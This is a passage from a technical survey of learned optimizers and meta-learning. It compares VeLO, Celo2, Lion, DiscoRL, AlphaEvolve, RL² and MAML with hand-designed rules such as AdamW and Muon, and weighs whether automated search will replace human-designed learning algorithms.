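Their argument about tuning concerns the planned number of training steps, which VeLO must be given in advance. When they gave it the number of steps that would fit in the full time limit, it failed to reach the training target on an advertising task. When they gave it 75% of that number, it reached the target in 6,088 seconds, within the limit of 11,387. On a task about molecules, it reached the target only with the full number.

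So VeLO does have a setting that matters. But a user usually knows roughly how long a run will last, and many hand-written learning-rate schedules need the same information. For example, Rezk and colleagues' schedules for Adam and its variants ended after a fixed number of steps, which they set at 75% of the number suggested for the benchmark.

Every model was trained for a fixed number of steps to compare the quality of solutions. Validation loss measures error on examples the model didn't train on, so lower is better. The hand-written optimizer had the lowest loss of the five.

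| Task | Training loss, hand-written | Training loss, VeLO | Validation loss, hand-written | Validation loss, VeLO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising data | 0.1220 | 0.1229 | 0.1237 | 0.1240 |
| Medical scans | 0.2692 | 0.2804 | 0.2850 | 0.2851 |
| ImageNet | 0.0470 | 0.1046 | 1.6345 | 1.5017 |
| Molecules | 0.0165 | 0.0153 | 0.0462 | 0.0522 |

VeLO came first in only two of the eight comparisons, although several of the differences were tiny. No hand-written optimizer came first in all eight either, so a user would have to try several to match the best results.

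The benchmark also scores how quickly each optimizer reaches a target. A score of 1 means the optimizer was the fastest on every task, and 0 means it was never close to the fastest or never reached the targets.

| Optimizer | Training target, by time | Training target, by steps | Validation target, by time | Validation target, by steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| NAdamW | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.49 | 0.36 |
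| VeLO | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| VeLO, given 75% of the steps | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.74 | 0.59 |

Adam was clearly faster at reducing the training loss, which is what Metz and colleagues had meta-trained VeLO to do. But VeLO scored best at reaching validation targets within the time limit, and users generally care more about performance on new examples. Rezk and colleagues think VeLO's validation result may be partly accidental. On several tasks, models overfit if they trained for too long, so an optimizer that reduced the training loss less effectively could do better on new examples.

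Both teams tested VeLO on ImageNet and the molecule task and got opposite results for training loss. Metz and colleagues found that VeLO matched or beat the best of 20 Adam runs on ImageNet but did worse on molecules. Rezk and colleagues found that it did worse than default Adam on ImageNet but better on molecules.

Different settings for Adam may explain the ImageNet results. Metz and colleagues always ran Adam with weight decay, which tends to raise training loss but improve performance on new images. Rezk and colleagues' default Adam had no weight decay. In their appendix, a tuned Adam run had a higher training loss than default Adam (0.55 compared with 0.05) but classified 77% of new images correctly, compared with 70% for default Adam and 73% for VeLO.

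Rezk and colleagues tested VeLO on only four tasks, too few to establish how it performs in general, and they chose the default settings themselves. Still, they deliberately picked tasks fairly close to those in VeLO's meta-training, which should have helped it. Their results are good evidence that the large speed-ups on VeLOdrome don't carry over to training in general, but weaker evidence that VeLO has no practical value, since it trained models reasonably well without any search for a learning rate.

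### Meta-training on a few small tasks

Later researchers tried to improve meta-generalization with far less computation. *Celo* (2025) cut meta-training to 24 hours on one GPU, using a few small image tasks varied by rescaling the models' weights. Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) report in *Celo2* that Celo outperformed tuned hand-written optimizers on a range of tasks but failed on large models, because it had learned the schedule of step sizes as well as the direction of each update.

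Benjamin Thérien and colleagues developed another approach, μLO, to make learned optimizers work on wider networks than those used in meta-training. It uses μP, a set of rules for adjusting a network's starting weights and step sizes to its width, so that settings found on a narrow network still suit a wide one.

In Celo2, the learned network determines only the direction of an update. The user sets the learning rate, and a fixed formula rescales each block of updates to a standard size. Moudgil and colleagues meta-trained the network for 4.5 GPU-hours on four sets of images, with every image shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. The inner runs lasted between 100 and 2,000 steps.

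Celo2 stably trained a language model with 1.3 billion parameters, about a million times larger than the models in meta-training, and did better than both VeLO and a tuned AdamW. On ImageNet, it ran for 50,000 steps, 25 times longer than any run in meta-training, and reached VeLO's final validation loss in about half as many steps. It also did about as well as AdamW at training agents to play Atari games, where VeLO stopped improving early.

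The researchers trained a 30-million-parameter language model with a simpler version of the optimizer to test which parts of the design mattered.

| Version | Validation loss |
|---|---|
| Standard version | 3.812 |
| Without the artificial variation of tasks | 4.417 |
| Without rescaling the updates | 3.961 |
| The network also chooses the size of each update | 3.900 |
| Four units per layer instead of eight | 4.128 |
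| 32 units per layer instead of eight | 3.869 |

The learned optimizer did better when people fixed the size of its updates than when the outer loop controlled that too. This may be because the best step size depends heavily on the model, so an outer loop trained only on tiny models can't learn the right step size for large ones.

Celo2 also avoids Byrnes's objection that an outer loop gets too little information from each slow evaluation. Its inner runs are so short and use so little compute that the outer loop can make 100,000 updates within a few hours. But meta-training includes no long runs or large models, so Celo2's success depends on meta-generalization.

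### Learning to handle long runs

Huang and colleagues think earlier researchers wasted much of their meta-training on the beginning of inner runs. Each run starts from random weights, so the optimizer is trained much more on early steps than on later ones. Celo2's run lengths, for example, follow a distribution with a median of about 450 steps and a maximum of 2,000.

The ELO method ("efficient long-horizon learning") saves the state of each run at its lowest loss, usually just before training stalls or diverges. Some later runs restart from that state, so the optimizer gets more training where it tends to fail.

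Starting from these difficult points made meta-training unstable at first. Huang and colleagues therefore first train the learned optimizer to imitate a hand-written one, scoring the direction and size of its updates separately. They then gradually replace this imitation score with the loss on the real task, so the learned optimizer can eventually outperform the one it copied.

Meta-training took less than seven hours on an Nvidia H100 GPU. Applying ELO to Celo2 produced an optimizer that beat tuned AdamW on every image and language task tested. On image tasks, it needed stronger data augmentation (larger random changes to the training images) because the models overfitted with the settings that suited AdamW. Users who replace AdamW may therefore have to retune other parts of training.

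*Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (October 2026) describes an even larger jump in run length. Its optimizer was meta-trained only on 160-step runs but successfully trained language models for 100,000 steps, 625 times as many. In the main version, it updated every part of the language model except the layers that handle input and output tokens. It also beat Adam on an image task and worked on networks that process graphs, which were not used in meta-training.

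Software has also made learned optimizers more practical. *PyLO* (2025) is a library for using VeLO and similar optimizers in PyTorch, a popular neural network toolkit. Its specialised code cuts their overhead by 86–88% compared with a straightforward PyTorch version, and it can train a billion-parameter transformer on a single chip.

### The comparison with Muon

AdamW is no longer the strongest hand-written competitor to learned optimizers. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, keeps a running average of past gradients and adjusts each matrix of updates so that it acts with roughly equal strength in every direction. This adjustment, called orthogonalization, amplifies changes that would otherwise be very small. Celo2 uses the same technique, and uses AdamW for some parameters, such as those that aren't arranged in matrices.

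One version of Celo2 differs from Muon only in that it orthogonalizes the output of its learned network instead of a running average of the gradients. On a language model with 124 million parameters, Celo2's final validation loss was 3.35588 and Muon's was 3.35636. The difference is only about 0.0005, so most of Celo2's advantage over AdamW in this test probably comes from orthogonalization, which is hand-designed rather than learned.

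ELO improved on this at small sizes. Its version of Celo2 reached a lower validation loss than Muon on language models with 30 million and 124 million parameters, but Muon was ahead again at 1.3 billion. Even that largest model is less than a hundredth the size of the full GPT-3, so these tests provide little evidence of how learned optimizers would perform on the largest models.

So far, these results fit Byrnes's expectations better than Clune's. The successful optimizers combine a small learned function with several hand-designed techniques, and imitating a hand-written rule helps produce the best of them. But the learned part works on tasks very different from those in meta-training, which was much less true in 2016. Metz and colleagues expect learned algorithms to replace the remaining hand-designed parts of machine learning as compute and data grow.

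### How much later training repays the cost

A learned optimizer has to save enough computation in later training to make up for its meta-training. Suppose meta-training costs $C$. If the optimizer needs a fraction $f$ of the usual number of steps, and each step costs $h$ times as much as usual, it saves the following share of each run's cost:

$$s = 1 - fh$$

It breaks even once people have used it for training that would otherwise have cost:

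$$B = \frac{C}{s}$$

For example, an optimizer that needs a quarter of the steps saves 75% of the compute if each step uses as much as usual, but only 50% if each step uses twice as much. The table shows how much ordinary training each optimizer would have to replace. The figures for VeLO are in TPU-months and the others are in GPU-hours.

| Saving per run | VeLO (4,000 TPU-months) | Celo2 (4.5 GPU-hours) | Celo2 with ELO (at most 7 H100-hours) |
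|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 400,000 | 450 | 700 |
| 10% | 40,000 | 45 | 70 |
| 50% | 8,000 | 9 | 14 |

Moudgil and colleagues estimate that VeLO's meta-training used about ten times as much compute as training GPT-3. If VeLO cut the compute for each training run by 10%, it would have to be used in about a hundred GPT-3-sized runs to save as much compute as its meta-training used. Metz and colleagues say meta-training used less than 10% of the TPUs' capacity for multiplying matrices. The estimate may therefore count the chips' capacity rather than the arithmetic they performed, though the chips were occupied either way.

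VeLO's meta-training took about 2.9 million TPU-hours. If each use saved half of a one-TPU-hour run, people would need to use it about 5.8 million times to recover that compute. VeLO can't train models as large as GPT-3 well, so the savings would have to come from training a great many small models.

VeLO looks more worthwhile if it also replaces tuning. A researcher who would otherwise try 15 learning rates, each in a one-hour run, could use one half-hour VeLO run and save 14.5 hours. VeLO would then break even after about 200,000 tasks. That is still a lot, but many people train small models and can all use the same optimizer.

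Meta-training Celo2 takes so little compute that even a 0.1% saving would make up for it after 4,500 GPU-hours of training. These figures leave out the experiments that researchers ran while designing each system, which could easily have used more compute than the final meta-training. Celo2's learning rate also still has to be tuned, and its developers tried seven values in most tests.

The main uncertainty now is whether the optimizer saves anything. Orthogonalization makes each Celo2 step take about 1.3 times as long as an Adam step, so Celo2 saves time only if it reaches the same loss in less than 77% of the steps Adam needs. A simpler version takes no longer than Adam but trains models less well. Both versions also need more memory than Adam because they keep more running averages for each weight.

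Muon also uses orthogonalization, so Celo2 has less of a speed disadvantage against it, but Celo2's advantage in loss is also tiny. At 1.3 billion parameters, Muon reached a lower loss than the ELO version of Celo2, so switching from Muon to the learned optimizer would save nothing that could offset even seven hours of meta-training.

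## Learning rules found by automated search

The update rules in VeLO and Celo2 are small neural networks, which are hard to interpret. Researchers can also search for rules written as ordinary programs, which engineers can read, simplify and compare with the rules they write themselves. If Clune is right that automated search will replace hand-designed learning algorithms, engineers should start to prefer the rules that searches find.

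### Programs evolved from basic operations

In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) tried to evolve complete learning programs. Each program has three parts, which set up its memory, make predictions, and learn from the correct answers. All three start empty, and the search can fill them using 65 mathematical operations that people typically learn by high school. In each cycle, the system picks a few programs at random, copies the best one, and randomly changes the copy, for example by inserting an instruction. The new program replaces the oldest one in the population.

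In one experiment, the programs had to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights. When the researchers used a single task, evolution produced a program with that network's weights written into it. When they used many tasks with different weights, evolution produced a program that learned the weights by backpropagation, the standard way to calculate gradients in a network with several layers. The varied environment thus led to learning rather than built-in knowledge, as Grimmer would expect. However, the researchers had made this search much easier by allowing only operations that such networks use and fixing the program's length to that of a known solution.

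A larger experiment without these restrictions ran 10,000 processes on tasks such as telling two kinds of object apart in tiny photographs. The best program classified 84.1% of new images correctly. A two-layer network got 82.2%, even though the researchers spent as much compute tuning it as they did finding and tuning the evolved program. Evolution also rediscovered several known techniques, such as combining the weights from different stages of training. But the programs couldn't represent convolution, a standard part of image networks, so nobody had a practical reason to switch to them.

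### Lion, an optimizer found by program search

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, used a similar search to improve on AdamW. They started every program in the population as a copy of AdamW and searched only for the update rule. Starting from AdamW mattered a lot. The best of more than two million random programs they tried on a small task was still much worse than AdamW.

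The search took about 3,000 chip-days on an early generation of Google's TPUs, roughly a fortieth of the chip time used to meta-train VeLO, which ran on different chips. Each test took up to 20 minutes on one chip, but the target training runs could be more than 10,000 times larger. Programs often kept improving on the small tasks while getting worse on larger ones, so the researchers tested promising programs on tasks 10 times larger, then tested the survivors on tasks 100 times larger.

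The program they chose still contained unnecessary steps, including an arcsine and a hyperbolic cosine. They removed these and rewrote the rest by hand to get Lion, short for "evolved sign momentum". If $g_t$ is a weight's gradient, $m_t$ its running average, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\lambda$ the strength of weight decay, Lion works as follows:

$$u_t = \text{sign}(0.9\,m_{t-1} + 0.1\,g_t)$$

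$$w_t = w_{t-1} - \eta\,(u_t + \lambda w_{t-1})$$

$$m_t = 0.99\,m_{t-1} + 0.01\,g_t$$

The sign function keeps only whether a number is positive or negative, so every weight moves by the same amount, apart from weight decay, whether its gradient is large or tiny. Lion also uses less memory than AdamW because it keeps one running average for each weight instead of two.

Chen and colleagues reported large gains on images. One network reached 77.4% accuracy on ImageNet with Lion and 75.5% with AdamW, and Lion cut the compute for some pretraining runs by up to five times. The gains on language were smaller. On their largest language dataset, models with up to 7.5 billion parameters predicted text no better when trained with Lion than with Adafactor, a hand-written relative of Adam. The Lion-trained models did slightly better on average when given one example of a task. Google adopted Lion for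 some of its products, including the model that predicts clicks on search ads.

### How Lion has done in independent tests

Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compared Lion with ten other optimizers on language models and tuned each one separately. Separate tuning matters because Lion works best with a weight decay of about 0.6, compared with 0.1 for AdamW, so testing both with the same settings is unfair to one of them. Lion sometimes did better than AdamW and otherwise needed at most about 5% more training, but its disadvantage grew with model size.

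Lion's results also depend on the batch size, the amount of data used for each update. Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, explain that small batches give noisy gradients, and noise can easily flip a sign. When they raised the batch size from 16,000 to 131,000 tokens, Lion improved greatly. At 262,000 tokens, it was close behind the two best optimizers. Chen and colleagues had also found that larger batches favour Lion.

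The strongest optimizers in both comparisons were designed by people. Wen and colleagues got the best results from Muon and other optimizers that treat a layer's weights as a matrix, while Semenov and colleagues preferred AdEMAMix and MARS, which are closer to AdamW. Wen and colleagues attribute much of this disagreement to batch size. They found that Muon's speed advantage over AdamW fell to about 10% at 1.2 billion parameters, and predicted it would disappear at 7 billion if the model trained on about 20 tokens per parameter.

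Later evidence is more favourable to the matrix methods. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (Khona, Vavre and colleagues, 2026) reports that Muon and SOAP, another hand-designed matrix method, consistently beat AdamW on models with several billion parameters. Khona, Vavre and colleagues trained these models on trillions of tokens, far more data per parameter than Wen and colleagues assumed in their prediction. According to *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), developers use Muon to pretrain frontier models such as the Kimi K2 line.

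Lion is an alternative to AdamW, especially when memory is limited, but language model developers who want something better than AdamW have mostly turned to rules designed by people. Lion's main idea, sign-based updates, may still be useful. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) reports a later evolutionary search that also arrived at sign-based updates, though it kept some of Adam's terms. That search used runs of only 500 steps, so its result is weak evidence about long training runs.

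### A learning rule for reinforcement learning

The best evidence for Clune's view comes from reinforcement learning. *DiscoRL* (Oh, Kemaev and colleagues, 2025) summarises a *Nature* paper in which a Google DeepMind team discovered a learning rule that outperformed many hand-designed ones.

A reinforcement learning agent chooses actions using a policy. It usually also makes predictions that help it learn, such as how much reward an action will eventually bring. People normally write the loss equations that determine what these predictions mean. In DiscoRL, the agent makes extra predictions with no fixed meaning, and a neural network called the meta-network defines the loss for both the policy and the predictions. The loss depends on the agent's predictions and the rewards it receives.

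The meta-network starts with random weights, so its first learning rule is random too. The search then repeats these steps:

1. Many agents train at once, each in its own environment. They all use the same meta-network.
2. The system estimates how well the agents perform after learning.
3. It calculates how a change in each of the meta-network's weights would have affected that performance, and adjusts the weights to improve it.

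If $\theta_i$ stands for the weights of agent $i$ and $g$ for those of the meta-network, the two loops have roughly this form:

$$\text{inner loop:}\quad \theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i - \alpha\,\nabla_{\theta_i} L_g(\theta_i)$$

$$\text{outer loop:}\quad g \leftarrow g + \beta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla_g J_i\big(\theta_i(g)\big)$$

Here $L_g$ is the loss that the meta-network defines, $J_i$ is agent $i$'s performance in its environment, $n$ is the number of agents, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the step sizes. The outer gradient is another hypergradient.

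The team produced two versions of the rule, whose names give the number of training environments.

| Version | Environments used to discover the rule | Unseen environments used to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Disco57 | 57 Atari games | ProcGen, DMLab-30, Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |
| Disco103 | The Atari games, ProcGen and DMLab-30 | Crafter, NetHack, Sokoban |

ProcGen is a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30 is a set of three-dimensional tasks. Crafter is a survival game, NetHack is a dungeon game, and Sokoban is a puzzle about pushing boxes. An agent must still learn each new game from scratch, but it uses the discovered rule without further meta-training.

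*[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a third-party summary, gives Disco57 an Atari score of 13.86, higher than the scores of earlier hand-designed rules. The score is an interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results so a few extreme games can't dominate. On the usual Atari scale, random play scores 0 and a human tester scores 1. This result doesn't measure meta-generalization, because the search used the same games to develop the rule.

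The tests on unseen environments are therefore more important. Oh and colleagues report that the rule beat the best existing methods or was competitive with them on several benchmarks, even where the images and available actions were very different. It also worked for agents that had many more parameters and trained on much more data than those used to discover it. VeLO, by contrast, became unreliable on larger models and longer runs.

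The rule also improved as the researchers increased the number, variety and difficulty of the training environments and the total experience. Disco103, for example, was stronger than Disco57. In a forerunner to this work, *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Oh et al. (2020) trained a rule only on toy environments and found that it could learn Atari games reasonably well. These results suggest that more varied training produces better learning rules, much as more data produces better language models.

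That training uses a lot of computation. Oh and colleagues describe running hundreds of agents in parallel and using several techniques to make the hypergradients practical to compute, but they don't give a figure for the total computation in their summary.

DiscoRL also weakens one of Byrnes's replies. He dismissed an earlier search partly because it supplied only a loss function with at most 104 bits of information. DiscoRL also supplies only a loss function, but it is a neural network that can hold far more information. The agents' extra predictions came to carry information nobody had specified, such as whether a large reward was coming and how uncertain the agent's future choices would be. But people still decided that the agent should have a policy, make predictions and learn by reducing a loss.

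The team has released Disco103 for anyone to use. The favourable comparisons come from its own developers, though, and Lion looked better in its developers' tests than in later ones.

### When a language model proposes the changes

AutoML-Zero and Lion depended on random changes. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced, has language models propose the changes instead, as the Darwin Gödel Machine does. It uses Google's Gemini models in this way:

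1. A person describes the problem and supplies an initial program and an evaluator, which is code that scores programs.
2. The system selects some earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt.
3. The Gemini models propose changes to the code. A fast model supplies many ideas and a more capable one supplies better ideas.
4. The system runs each new program and scores it.
5. It stores promising programs in the database and starts again.

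Google DeepMind used AlphaEvolve to speed up Gemini's training, which involves multiplying large matrices. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide one such operation into smaller pieces, which made the operation 23% faster and reduced Gemini's total training time by 1%. The total reduction was small because the operation accounts for only about 4 to 5% of training time, if the two figures are exact.

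The change made the same calculation faster without affecting what Gemini learned from its data, so it isn't a new learning rule. AlphaEvolve's method for scheduling work in Google's data centres, which recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources, isn't one either.

AlphaEvolve has also changed learning procedures. In one experiment, it revised the optimizer, starting weights and loss of a program that uses gradients to search for ways to multiply matrices. The improved program found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a 1969 method needs. According to a summary of *Discovering Multi-Agent Learning Algorithms with LLMs*, AlphaEvolve also produced a new learning algorithm for games with hidden information. The algorithm learns by tracking how much better its past choices could have been, and it reportedly outperformed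 the best existing methods.

AlphaEvolve's practical use has grown. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) describes it as a regular tool for designing Google's next TPUs, and reports that the payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models while improving the model's quality. These are the companies' own figures, and they don't show how much of the improvement came from changes to how the model learns.

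People also do more of the work than the five steps suggest. Google DeepMind says it could set up most of its mathematical experiments within hours. But *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how experts use AlphaEvolve, found that the experts spent many months discovering unstated constraints and adjusting the scores to guide it towards valid solutions. If the evaluator rewards the wrong thing, the search will produce the wrong program, so part of the design work has moved from writing algorithms to specifying what counts as success.

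### AI systems doing AI research

In Byrnes's preferred comparison, the outer loop is engineers revising their code between training runs. AI systems now do some of that work without a formal evolutionary search. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of Claude's code has become Anthropic's main bottleneck. But the 80% figure doesn't show who decided what to build, and most of a company's code has nothing to do with learning rules.

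Anthropic published a more relevant, self-reported figure in September 2026. It used its own models to rate how much of its AI research and development Claude led under human supervision, and the share rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August. In its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published the same month, Anthropic also reported finding no sustained doubling of progress that it could attribute to AI.

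They are also compatible. Suppose the 26% would otherwise have taken 26% of the researchers' time, and Claude did it instantly. If everything else took as long as before, the company would progress only about 1.35 times as fast:

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.26} \approx 1.35$$

The real effect could be larger if Claude also speeds up the work that people lead, or smaller if checking Claude's work takes a lot of time. The Decoder reports that Anthropic thinks it is heading toward AI making research more efficient while people keep control of its direction. AI systems increasingly propose and carry out the changes, but people still choose the goals and do much of the checking.

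This makes the difference between Byrnes's and Clune's positions less clear. If an AI system reads the results of an experiment, works out what went wrong and rewrites the training code, it is automating the outer loop, as Clune proposed. But it is working much as Byrnes expected human engineers to work.

### What the searches start with

Evolution had no earlier designs to copy, whereas all of these searches depend on human choices.

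| Search | Starting point | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| AutoML-Zero | Empty programs | The operations, the three-part structure and the tasks |
| Lion | AdamW | The operations, the gradients, the tasks and the final simplification |
| DiscoRL | A random meta-network | The agent's basic design, the method of adjusting weights and the environments |
| AlphaEvolve | A working program and a trained language model | The problem, the initial program and the evaluator |

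AutoML-Zero comes closest to starting from nothing, and it produced the least useful results. Real and colleagues acknowledge that even here their choice of structure favoured some kinds of algorithm. DiscoRL is the best counterexample, because its rule starts out random and becomes competitive with the best human-designed rules. But it searches within a framework that reinforcement learning researchers took decades to develop.

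AlphaEvolve starts with the most human knowledge. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) attributes AlphaEvolve's creative changes to its language models' pretraining on algorithms, research papers and mathematics. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) also describes a person setting up each run with expert instructions and example code.

Automated searches for learning rules start with many parts that people had already found but that evolution had to produce. This head start is an advantage for someone who wants to build better AI, but it means we can't use the small amount of computation in these searches to estimate how much evolution needed.

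## Whether trained networks learn new tasks as efficiently as people

The last two sections covered searches for better ways to change a network's weights. An outer loop can also train a network that learns while its weights stay fixed, by storing new information in its activity, meaning the numbers that pass through its units. In-context learning works this way. Cotra was looking for such a learner in 2020 when she asked whether any model could learn an unfamiliar video game as fast as a person.

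### Learning in a network's activity

Two groups published the same method in November 2016. In *RL²*, Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016) noted that the best programs needed nearly 40 days of non-stop play to master an Atari game, while a human player needed two hours. They blamed the programs' lack of prior knowledge. They used a slow learning algorithm to train a network that could learn quickly by itself, rather than designing a faster algorithm. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), at DeepMind, presented the same method in *Learning to reinforcement learn*.

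Both used a recurrent network that receives its own last action, $a_{t-1}$, and the reward that followed, $r_{t-1}$. It combines these with its hidden state, $h_{t-1}$, and chooses the next action:

$$h_t = f_W(h_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, r_{t-1}), \qquad a_t \sim \pi_W(h_t)$$

The outer loop adjusts the weights $W$ to increase the total reward over many tasks. The hidden state resets between tasks but not during a task. The network has no explicit instruction to explore, but as *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains, maximizing reward over the whole task makes it worthwhile to find out early what kind of task it is.

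The simplest example is a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two arms, each with its own unknown chance of paying out. Wang and colleagues drew both chances at random between 0 and 1 and gave the network 100 pulls. If an arm has paid $s$ times in $n$ pulls, the best estimate of its chance is $(s+1)/(n+2)$. The table tracks three pulls. The last two columns are for a different set of machines, on which one arm pays 90% of the time and the other 10%.

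| Pull | Result | Arm A, independent arms | Arm B, independent arms | Arm A, linked arms | Arm B, linked arms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | A pays | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.18 |
| 2 | A doesn't pay | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | B pays | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

After the second pull, the independent arms look equally good, but B is the better choice because less is known about it. Suppose two pulls remain. A win on B would raise its estimate to 0.67, whereas a win on A would raise A's only to 0.60. If the player then picks whichever arm looks better, starting with B earns 1.083 on average and starting with A earns 1.05:

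$$\text{B first: } 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.67 + 0.5 \times 0.5 \approx 1.083$$

$$\text{A first: } 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1.05$$

The outer loop favours weights that make the hidden state track something equivalent to these estimates, because such weights earn more reward, although the network contains no such formula. According to *Modeling Human Exploration Through Resource-Rational Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a network whose meta-training reaches its optimum will mimic the best possible strategy for the distribution of bandits it trained on.

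Linked arms need a different strategy, because each pull gives information about both arms. Standard bandit algorithms don't use the information about the other arm, but a network trained on linked arms can learn to use it. Wang and colleagues present this as the main attraction of the method.

They trained their network on 20,000 independent bandits, froze its weights, and tested it on new ones. It lost less reward than two well-known hand-designed algorithms, UCB and Thompson sampling, though more than the Gittins index, which is optimal for this problem. When they removed the reward from its inputs, the network did no better than chance.

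Duan and colleagues tried larger bandits. The table gives the average total reward.

| Bandit | Random choice | Gittins index | UCB | RL² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 arms, 100 pulls | 49.9 | 78.3 | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| 50 arms, 100 pulls | 49.8 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 84.9 |
| 50 arms, 500 pulls | 249.6 | 463.7 | 457.6 | 438.9 |

RL² fell behind on the longest and hardest version of the task. To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to imitate the Gittins index, and it performed as well as the index did. So the network could implement a better learning algorithm than the one the outer loop had found.

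These learners also had very little capacity to store what they learned. Wang and colleagues' network had 48 recurrent units, which means roughly 10,000 weights but fewer than 100 numbers in its state. Byrnes pointed out this mismatch with brains. The tasks were also simple, and *A Survey of Deep Meta-Learning* (2020) still described better performance on complex tasks as a direction for future research, which agrees with Cotra's assessment that year.

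### MAML and the choice of starting weights

MAML, which McCoy and Griffiths used to prepare a network for learning language, is short for model-agnostic meta-learning. Chelsea Finn, Pieter Abbeel and Sergey Levine introduced it in 2017. With one inner step of gradient descent, task $i$ turns the starting weights $\theta$ into:

$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta)$$

The outer loop then improves the starting weights according to how well the updated weights do on new examples of each task:

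$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta\, \nabla_\theta \sum_i L_i(\theta_i')$$

In the one-weight example near the start, where the tasks had ideal weights of 4 and 6, MAML would arrive at a starting weight of 5.

RL² has to discover a whole learning algorithm, whereas MAML starts with gradient descent, which people designed. If a task is unlike anything in meta-training, MAML can still make progress through gradient descent, only more slowly. RL² can't do this because its weights are frozen during the task. But gradient descent handles bandits poorly, because one pull gives a very noisy gradient and the update rule has no mechanism for trying an arm to learn about it.

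### Miconi's three loops

An animal's brain learns both by changing its synapses over days and by holding what it needs for the next few seconds in its ongoing activity. Thomas Miconi thinks this makes the usual comparison with biology ambiguous. If RL² is a model of the brain, its outer loop corresponds more naturally to synaptic change during life than to evolution, and its inner loop corresponds to working memory. On that reading, a language model's pretraining is like a lifetime's learning, and the only counterpart to evolution is the work of the engineers who design the model.

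Miconi (2021), in *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, built a system with all three levels.

| Loop | What it runs over | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution | 1,000 generations of 1,000 networks | Innate weights and the plasticity of each connection |
| Task | 400 attempts at one task, which make up a lifetime | Learned changes to the connections |
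| Episode | The moments of one attempt, lasting a simulated second | Activity |

In each attempt, a network of 70 neurons receives two signals in succession, each 0 or 1, and has to answer 0 or 1. It must store the first signal until the second arrives. It then receives a reward that depends on how close its answer was to the correct one. There are 16 possible tasks, one for each way of assigning answers to the four pairs of signals.

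The strength of the connection between two neurons is:

$$W_{ij} + \Pi_{ij}\,P_{ij}(t)$$

$W_{ij}$ is the innate weight and $\Pi_{ij}$ is the innate plasticity, which sets how much learning can alter that connection. Both stay fixed during life. $P_{ij}$ starts at zero, and a hand-written rule updates it after each attempt by strengthening random variations in activity that came before a reward. Each network's fitness depended only on its last 100 attempts, so evolution selected for performance after learning rather than at birth.

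Miconi's main test was whether the evolved networks could learn to report whether the two signals were the same, a task he had withheld from evolution. He had also removed the opposite task, reporting whether they were different, because a network could have solved one by reversing its answers to the other. That left 14 tasks for evolution. Networks from the first generation hardly learned the withheld task, while evolved ones learned it over a few hundred attempts. In separate runs, evolved networks also learned three easier withheld tasks: reporting the first signal, answering 1 only to a 1 followed by a 0, and answering 0 only to two 1s.

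When Miconi switched off plasticity, the networks learned neither the training tasks nor the withheld one. He concludes that a network this small, with 70 neurons, can't handle two levels of learning in its activity alone. A much larger network might manage it.

Lifetime learning changed these networks surprisingly little. In a typical run, the innate weights ranged from about −1.6 to 1.8, but the learned values stayed between −0.11 and 0.11. Evolution had apparently produced networks that needed only small adjustments, which fits Zador's view that animals learn quickly because of innate structure.

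The system differs from nature in important ways. Its genome has two numbers for every connection, so there is no genomic bottleneck. The outer loop estimates a gradient with evolution strategies, as VeLO's did. Each network learns a single task and then starts again. The search took about 400 million attempts to produce a learner that still needs hundreds of attempts at a task with four possible inputs. The result is good evidence that an outer loop can build a learner for tasks it never encountered, but the unseen tasks came from a very small family.

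### How transformers learn in context

A transformer doesn't have the tiny hidden state that Byrnes describes as a problem, because attention gives it access to the stored results of processing every earlier token. Researchers only partly understand how it learns from those results.

The best-understood mechanism is the "induction head", which copies patterns from earlier in the text. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic described it in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and "Mrs" appears again, an induction head finds the earlier "Mrs" and makes "Dalloway" more likely to come next. These heads appear quite suddenly early in training, at the same time as the model becomes much better at using its context.

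A bolder proposal is that transformers carry out gradient descent internally. It rests on a piece of algebra. Suppose the input contains pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and the model has to predict $y$ for a new $x$. A linear model that starts at zero and takes one step of gradient descent on the squared error would predict:

$$\hat{y} = \eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

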